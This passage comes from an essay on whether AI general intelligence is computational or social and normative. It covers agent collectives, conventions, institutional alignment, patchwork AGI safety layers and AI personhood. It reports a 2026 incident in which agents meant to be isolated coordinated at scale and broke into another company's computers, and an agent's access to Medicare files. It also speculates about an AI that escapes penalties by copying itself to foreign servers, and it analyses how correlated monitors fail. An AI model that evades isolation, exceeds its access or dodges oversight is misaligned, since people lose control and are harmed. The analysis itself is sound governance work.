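| School problems with the facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were correct |
| Giving the next number in a count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were correct |

Two leading models working alone got 14.3% and 20.0% of the 35 academic questions that received comments right, compared with 8.6% for the discussions. More than three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant. Li and colleagues removed comments that stated an answer and gave the rest to nine models as hints. Three models did better with the hints, one did the same and five did worse.

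MoltBook therefore fails the researchers' definition of collective intelligence, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models had to answer while agents on MoltBook could ignore the question. Agents who attempted the school problems nearly always combined the scattered facts correctly, so the society mostly lacked participation, not ability. Li and colleagues accordingly conclude only that large numbers alone don't produce collective intelligence. Evans and colleagues could agree, since they want people to design institutions and roles for agents.

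The same data bear on whether MoltBook contains a practice of giving reasons. Ann and Ben needed at least three moves to settle whether she was entitled to her claim: the claim, an objection and a defence. Across MoltBook, discussions rarely got beyond one round of replies, even under the most popular posts. An agent on MoltBook may make what looks like a claim, but rarely has to defend it.

### Group agents

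Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They require a superintelligent system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. They allow that such a system might consist of millions of copies running in parallel, and they set the standard this high partly to avoid saying where an individual ends and a collective begins. Their definition is therefore neutral about the bearer claim.

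The idea of a group agent comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can have beliefs and goals distinct from its members'. This could happen, for example, when three AI agents advise a hospital that should operate only if a tumour is dangerous and the patient is strong enough for surgery.

| | Is the tumour dangerous? | Is the patient strong enough? | Should the hospital operate? |
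|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote only on the last question, the group advises against surgery, even though its majority views on the first two questions imply that surgery is right. To be consistent, the group could vote on the first two questions and base its recommendation on those votes. It would then recommend surgery although two of its three members oppose it. If the doctor asks for reasons, the group can cite its two majority views, but most of its members do not hold both.

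This example gives the bearer claim a clear sense in which a group can hold a position of its own. It also fits the computational view, because a computer could apply the rule that combines the members' votes into the group's position. But it gives no reason to say that only the group is intelligent, because each member must be able to weigh the evidence.

Genewein and colleagues describe several ways a collective might outperform its members. Agents could divide a problem among specialists, trade in markets, or answer to a central coordinator that can communicate with all of them at once. They think human organisations gain from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. Today's AI collectives gain mostly from working in parallel, because their specialists are often the same model with different instructions. They consider it an open question whether a group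 of such copies can gain more than parallelism. Results with personas are discouraging, but a persona such as a Zen master changes how a model talks without giving it expertise.

### Conventions

A convention is a pattern of behavior that each member of a group follows because the others do. It becomes a norm only when members treat departures from it as incorrect.

Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli studied how naming conventions form in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). In each round, two agents built from language models chose a name from a list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and was not told it belonged to a larger population. Populations of 24 or more agents still settled on a single name. Some names won more often than others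 even when individual agents had no initial preference for them. This collective bias gives modest support to the idea that groups have properties their members lack.

The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and a large enough minority of them could convert the whole population. The other agents could not rebuke this minority. They only lost points when they met one of its members, and eventually switching earned them more points. The experiment therefore shows that language models can form conventions without a leader, but not that they form norms.

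Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, started with agents that had no language. Two agents had to cooperate, each knowing something the other needed, and they could exchange only seven different signals. Through reinforcement learning, they developed a code for reporting their own states. When the environment sent each signal back to its sender, the agents also learned to detect when it differed from the one they had meant to send. Wu and Xiao are interested in the preconditions of consciousness, but their result also bears on Brandom's harder question, whether computers could give meanings to their messages without our help. The agents created a useful code, but a signal that reliably reports a state resembles the parrot's squawk more than a claim, because the partner can't ask the sender to justify it.

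In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the security incident that July. This shows coordination on a large scale, but a message count can't show that the agents had norms. That would require evidence that they shared rules and corrected, punished or shut out agents that broke them.

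### Enforcement

Simpler agents have learned to enforce rules. In *Spurious Normativity Enhances Learning of Compliance and Enforcement Behavior in Artificial Agents* (2022), Raphael Köster and colleagues trained agents to gather berries in a simulated world. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its delayed effect made it hard for the agents to learn to avoid it. In some communities this berry was taboo. Eating it left a mark that other agents could see, and they earned a reward for punishing the marked agent. In other communities, a harmless berry was taboo as well. This pointless rule helped the agents learn to enforce and obey the useful one, apparently by giving them more practice at punishing and being punished.

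These agents had more than a convention, because they punished those that broke the taboo. But the researchers had decided what was taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them. An agent could therefore earn rewards by learning to punish any marked agent, without understanding the taboo.

Eugene Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues removed part of this scaffolding in 2023. Their agents observed which actions others punished, learned to predict what the group would disapprove of, and had a built-in motive to disapprove of the same things. Different communities could then settle on different rules. The agents' behavior can arguably still count as normative even though the motive to conform was programmed, because children may also be born with such a motive, and their protests when a puppet makes a wrong move are still taken to involve norms.

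None of these agents can dispute a punishment. An agent punished for eating the harmless berry can't point out that the berry is harmless, and its community can't consider the point and drop the rule. Agents built from language models could at least raise that objection. Researchers could give a group of them a pointless taboo and see whether the agents enforce it, ask what it is for, and eventually abandon it because one of them gave a good reason.

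## What each view implies for building and governing AI

The two views lead to different plans for making a system more generally intelligent. Suppose the hospital whose system recommends doses can afford one change. It could buy a version that reads scans more accurately and learns new procedures from fewer examples. It could have engineers add a lasting record of the system's advice, so that when a doctor questions an earlier diagnosis, the system can justify it, or withdraw it and alert everyone who relied on it. Or it could leave the program unchanged and give it a formal post, with duties, a complaints procedure and a registration that the hospital can suspend.

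| Account | Better scans, faster learning | Lasting record of advice | Same program, formal post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational view | Progress towards AGI | Progress only if it improves performance or learning | No change |
| Schlangen | More skill, but no closer to taking part in norms | Progress, if the system explains itself and responds to correction | Little change unless the system behaves differently |
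| Fenoglio | No closer to understanding | No closer to understanding | Possibly a change, because the system's position is different |

Defenders of the social-normative view therefore disagree about who must do the work. Schlangen's account gives engineers a list of tasks, whereas on Fenoglio's account only institutions could do what is needed. Schlangen and Fenoglio would both want to watch the system for months, not just test it for an afternoon. When the company replaces the model, for example, somebody has to decide whether the new version inherits the old one's commitments, as a new finance director inherits a company's debts. They couldn't decide this from a higher benchmark score.

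Supporters of the computational view can forecast progress partly from the supply of computation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". They are unsure how much this will improve capability. The forecast also leaves out responsibility, which is important on the social-normative view, because a model could produce ten times as many diagnoses without taking responsibility for any of them.

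Engineers already combine computational and social approaches, and they can do so without deciding which view of intelligence is right. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes to superintelligence that could be pursued in parallel: scaling up present methods, finding new ones, assembling large groups of agents, and using AI to improve AI. Training on human feedback builds people's judgments into a model's parameters. Companies also give agents memories that last between tasks, and protocols for finding other agents and passing work to them.

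### Learning what people approve of

Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people want, and the usual method is to train them on human preferences. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) compares the people who rate a model's answers to jurors rather than voters. A company can give them a rubric and tell them to apply it regardless of their own preferences. The model then learns the company's idea of a good answer.

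Evans and colleagues liken this training to a parent correcting a child and argue that it can't scale to billions of agents. That isn't quite right, because a company can correct one model and then copy it a billion times. Scaling is still difficult because the copies will meet more kinds of situation than the raters considered. For example, a blunt prognosis may suit a doctor who asked for one but not a frightened patient, and a model that can't tell which of them is asking will sometimes answer one of them badly.

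Leibo and colleagues would replace alignment with appropriateness, which depends on who is speaking to whom, where and for what purpose. They reject the idea that people share a deep objective that an AI system could learn and pursue. In their view, societies work despite disagreements about values because courts, votes and ordinary manners keep those disagreements under control. Language models make this approach more practical. In 2016 safety researchers worried about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. A language model can already make this distinction, and someone can tell it to act as a human cleaner would.

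Under their plan, one company supplies a base model and is responsible for basic safety, while communities and developers adapt copies to their own standards. For example, members of a web forum could teach a moderation bot by approving or disapproving of its actions, though each member would be tempted to leave the teaching to the others.

A model that learns in this way will pick up a community's bad standards as readily as its good ones. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and they admit that there is no single answer to when the base model's supplier should step in. They define norms by what people generally encourage or discourage, whereas Brandom holds that a whole community can approve of something incorrect. They mention Rosa Parks as someone who broke a norm to weaken it. Her refusal to give up her seat was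 inappropriate by the prevailing standards of Montgomery's buses in 1955. A system that learned only what people punish would have advised her to comply, and to advise her well it would have had to consider whether the rule was just.

### Rules, roles and institutions

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who worked on the experiment with taboo berries, puts more weight on the institutions that settle which rules are in force. She and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2019 that a robot's reward, like a contract, can never cover everything. A robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its way. A human employee would walk round the vase, because custom and law fill in what her contract leaves out. On this approach, AI agents need both normative infrastructure, such as courts and public registers, and normative competence, which is the ability to find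 out what the rules require and apply them to a new case.

An agent can have this kind of competence without being committed to the rules. A skilled tax evader knows what the authorities punish and how they detect it. An agent that predicts penalties equally well may obey only when it expects to be caught and has something to lose. Hadfield could reply that the law restrains many people in the same way, and that a society doesn't need everyone to be sincere. That is a good reply as long as penalties work, but they may not work on an AI that, unlike a tax evader, can leave copies of itself on servers in other countries.

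Evans and colleagues also turn to institutions. They propose "institutional alignment", which would give AI agents the equivalent of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies, with defined roles, some filled by people, that check one another. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might test whether a government risk assessment meets constitutional standards. The proposal draws on the US founders' principle that no concentration of power should regulate itself.

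Evans and colleagues think who fills a role matters less than whether the occupant can perform it, just as a trial needs a judge but not a particular one. This leaves out part of what makes a judge trustworthy. She has sworn an oath, and she can lose her office and her liberty if she takes a bribe. If an AI auditor approves a discriminatory algorithm, its operators can replace it, but nobody has shown that replacement would matter to the auditor as dismissal matters to her. The threat acts on the operators instead. Evans and colleagues can accept this because they keep people in the institutions. But they argue that a financial regulator staffed by graduates with spreadsheets can't police trading by AI, so the people who hold the auditors to account would need much better ways to check them.

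### When no single agent is general

A group of AI systems might also have general intelligence even if no single system does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this patchwork AGI in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). In their example, a coordinating agent has to produce a financial report. It assigns one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and another to write code that looks for trends, then combines the results. None of them could have produced the report alone. The poor results of debate among language models are only weak evidence against this idea, because the agents in the example have different skills.

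Patchwork AGI would be a "state of affairs" and not an entity. This is a version of the bearer claim and, as with the imaginary swarm, it fits the computational view. To recognise patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across enough kinds of task, and for clusters of agents that stay together and exchange a lot of information. They acknowledge that it may not be clear when patchwork AGI has arrived.

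They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which agents trade services, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. The market would be a sandbox, a controlled environment with limited connections to the outside. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) points out that such economies can be more or less permeable, and can arise by design or spontaneously.

Inside the market, each agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner. Before a high-stakes task, it would deposit money, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. An agent that filled a shared database with text that was 95% redundant would pay a high fee, because the extra text would make everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. If transactions suddenly accelerated, automatic brakes would make them more expensive or stop them.

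The scheme's proposed penalties include forfeiting a deposit, which is like the beating in Brandom's example of the hut, and losing credentials, which takes away a permission. But its AI judges return only a pass or a fail. An agent that could dispute the verdict, and sometimes get it overturned, would come closer to participating in a practice of giving reasons.

Tomašev and colleagues say that the layers will be robust only if their failures are largely unrelated. If two overseers each miss one attack in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both when their mistakes are independent, but one in ten still does when they are copies of one model with the same blind spot. The scheme also relies on people to approve consequential actions. If a thousand agents each proposed one action a minute and each check took a minute, a thousand people would have to check without a break. Closing the sandbox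 would reduce this burden, but it would also prevent the agents from doing most of the work that makes them valuable.

### Minds or social technologies?

In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. They reject the view of these models as developing minds. A price summarises what many buyers and sellers know and discards most of the detail, and a language model similarly summarises an enormous amount of human writing. On this view, governments should ask who controls the summary, what it leaves out and who profits from it, and worry less about whether the model is becoming generally intelligent.

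This description fits a doctor looking up a drug interaction well. It is less helpful for systems that act, as the models in the July 2026 incident did when they broke into another company's computers, which libraries don't do. Markets and bureaucracies can also do harm that nobody intended, so calling a model a social technology doesn't make it safe. But the people overseeing an AI agent also need to predict what it will try next, and treating it as pursuing a goal often helps. Evans uses both descriptions. He is the first author of the essay on institutional alignment, which predicts a society of "socially intelligent minds", most of them not biological.

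### Human responsibility or artificial persons

Fenoglio argues that because only people take part in the practice of giving reasons, responsibility for AI systems stays with the people and institutions that design, authorise, deploy and tolerate them. He calls alignment "constraint engineering" and thinks engineers should treat AI failures as product faults, like fluttering wings or weakening metal in an aircraft, rather than as a conflict with an agent. He fears that researchers who look for intentions inside the machine will neglect the institutions around it. He also objects to describing weapons as autonomous, because this hides the people who authorised their use.

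His conclusion makes it harder for a company to blame its product, but it only works if there is a person or institution to hold responsible. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner has died, and then harms someone. Fenoglio could blame everybody who tolerated the system, but responsibility spread so widely is hard to enforce against anyone. Sparrow and Flenady warn that even when a system has an operator, it can be unjust to hold her responsible for something she could neither control nor verify.

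Maritime law offers a precedent for dealing with AI systems that have no owner. Shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay a claim. A court could similarly seize an AI agent's funds or stop its software. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 for a different reason, to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with the river and their duty to care for it. Leibo and colleagues therefore treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up as they need. A society might let people sue an AI agent without giving it a vote or first deciding whether it was conscious.

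Fenoglio can accept all this, since arresting a ship doesn't make it a speaker. A more practical worry is that a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent with $500 in its account, let the victims sue the agent, and start another one. Arresting a ship works because ships are valuable. Lawmakers would have to make agents carry insurance in proportion to the harm they could do, and keep any owners liable.

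Wolfendale wants much more than legal personhood. In his Aeon essay, he proposes building artificial persons who can question their own motives, and living with them as equals. He proposes this partly because he worries about handing decisions to agents that can make mistakes but can't be responsible for them, which would make it harder for people to challenge and correct the choices that shape their lives. He also worries that if machines without tastes of their own supplied each person with music and films that match their preferences, people would have fewer occasions to argue about what is good.

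The dangers he describes also support a much simpler remedy. If people lose something when unaccountable machines make their decisions, they can keep making the important decisions themselves. Building machines that are our equals would rule out many safety measures. Tomašev and colleagues want authorised overseers to be able to stop any agent safely, but stopping an equal, like stopping a person, would require a justification that it could contest. An equal that could make a million copies of itself would also be hard to include in an election.

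Wolfendale calls artificial persons "children by any other name", and he could reply that parents already create people whose choices they can't control. This makes the proposal less strange, but unlike parents, the makers of the first artificial person would not know even roughly what sort of being they were creating. If personhood can come in parts, as Leibo and colleagues argue, a society could start by giving the new beings a few rights and duties and see how they handled them. Wolfendale might object that someone still being tested in this way is not yet an equal.

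### What present rules assume

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. If training such a model took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), regulators presume that it has high-impact capabilities and so poses a systemic risk. Unless the provider successfully contests this, it must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, among other duties, which began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and can consider how many people and businesses use it.

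The presumption fits the computational view because it uses computation as a sign of capability, regardless of the model's place in any practice. Lawmakers could support it without holding that view, because a company can estimate the amount of computation before it finishes training. The number of users does concern the model's place in society, but it indicates only how far the model's effects could spread, not whether the model can take responsibility for them.

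Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective. If they cut the necessary computation to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, after three years a developer could match a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations by using about $3.7 \times 10^{23}$. The Commission can update the threshold, but it would have to keep doing so. The threshold could also miss patchwork AGI, because it applies to each model separately. Five specialised models trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations each would together have used twice the threshold, yet none would trigger the presumption, even if together they could do things that a single model above the threshold could not.

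Rules on audits and accountability, such as Illinois's SB 315, are closer to Fenoglio's position because they concern the conduct of organisations. Sparrow and Flenady's argument suggests that an audit should cover how people use a system as well as how reliably it works. If police use a prediction system to justify arrests in a community they have long over-policed, an expert can certify that the system works reliably, but somebody also has to defend what the police do with its predictions. Sparrow and Flenady accept that a long record of reliable performance may be enough without a full explanation of the machine's inner workings, but the people affected must be able to assess how others use it.

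The EU's rules for general-purpose models and rules on audits conflict less than they seem to. The EU uses computation to identify the models that need most attention, but it imposes the duties on their providers, not on the models. Providers of more capable models have more duties. A regulator can therefore take a computational approach to deciding which systems matter and still agree with Fenoglio about who is accountable for them.

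### OpenAI and the Medicare files

At an Australian parliamentary hearing in October 2026, OpenAI answered for its agent's access to files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A supporter of the computational view would ask how the agent came to open the files, what objective it had, how it represented its permissions, and whether it would do the same again. A supporter of the social-normative view would also ask who had to justify the access, to whom, and what would happen if the justification failed.

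Parliament put that second question to the company, as Fenoglio would recommend. Companies decide what permissions their agents have and how closely to monitor them, so OpenAI could be asked to defend those decisions even if nobody there had intended the access. Holding the company responsible also reduces the injustice that worries Sparrow and Flenady. It might be wrong to blame one engineer for an action she couldn't have foreseen, but an organisation can still be at fault for running an agent it couldn't supervise. The agent's records could help investigators, as a flight recorder does, without counting as testimony.

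Nothing like the arrest of a ship was needed here, because the agent had an owner who answered for it. Treating the agent as a person might have made matters worse by giving the company someone else to blame. The case would be harder for Fenoglio if the agent had been running without an owner on rented servers abroad. His principle would still imply that some human was responsible, but a parliamentary committee would have had nobody to question.

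A hearing can obtain an explanation from a company and embarrass the people who give it, but to prevent another incident, someone must be able to change the agent's permissions or behaviour and check that the change worked. For that, investigators need the kind of technical evidence that the computational view considers most important.

### Who may declare AGI?

Under an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Previously, the decision had been up to OpenAI's board. OpenAI was to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft was to keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first.

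A panel was better than letting OpenAI decide alone, since the company would have gained from declaring AGI early. But the experts would still have to decide what to look for. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so a panel that applied this definition would be judging only that kind of work, and it could be wrong about that, as doctors can be wrong about a tumour. Experts who accepted the constitution claim would also have to study how people treat the system, and on Fenoglio's version of the claim, no test of the system alone could be enough.

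The panel would have reported what a system could do, and its verdict would also have changed what two companies owed each other. These two roles are easy to confuse. The Supreme Court's ruling on tomatoes likewise changed what importers owed but gave botanists no reason to reclassify them. The attribution claim is true of AGI as a contract term, because the parties can agree that whatever the panel recognises will count, but it doesn't follow that the panel's vote could make a machine intelligent.

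The panel would also have had trouble with patchwork AGI. OpenAI could submit a model for examination, but a network of agents from many companies might have general abilities that no single company had built or could claim.

In April 2026 the two companies changed their agreement so that OpenAI's payments no longer depended on its technological progress. Much less money then depended on the definition of general intelligence, and the change was probably easier than agreeing on one. A regulator who wanted AGI to trigger new duties could similarly tie each duty to a specific ability or risk. For example, a rule about agents that can open medical records could protect patients without anyone having to declare those agents generally intelligent.
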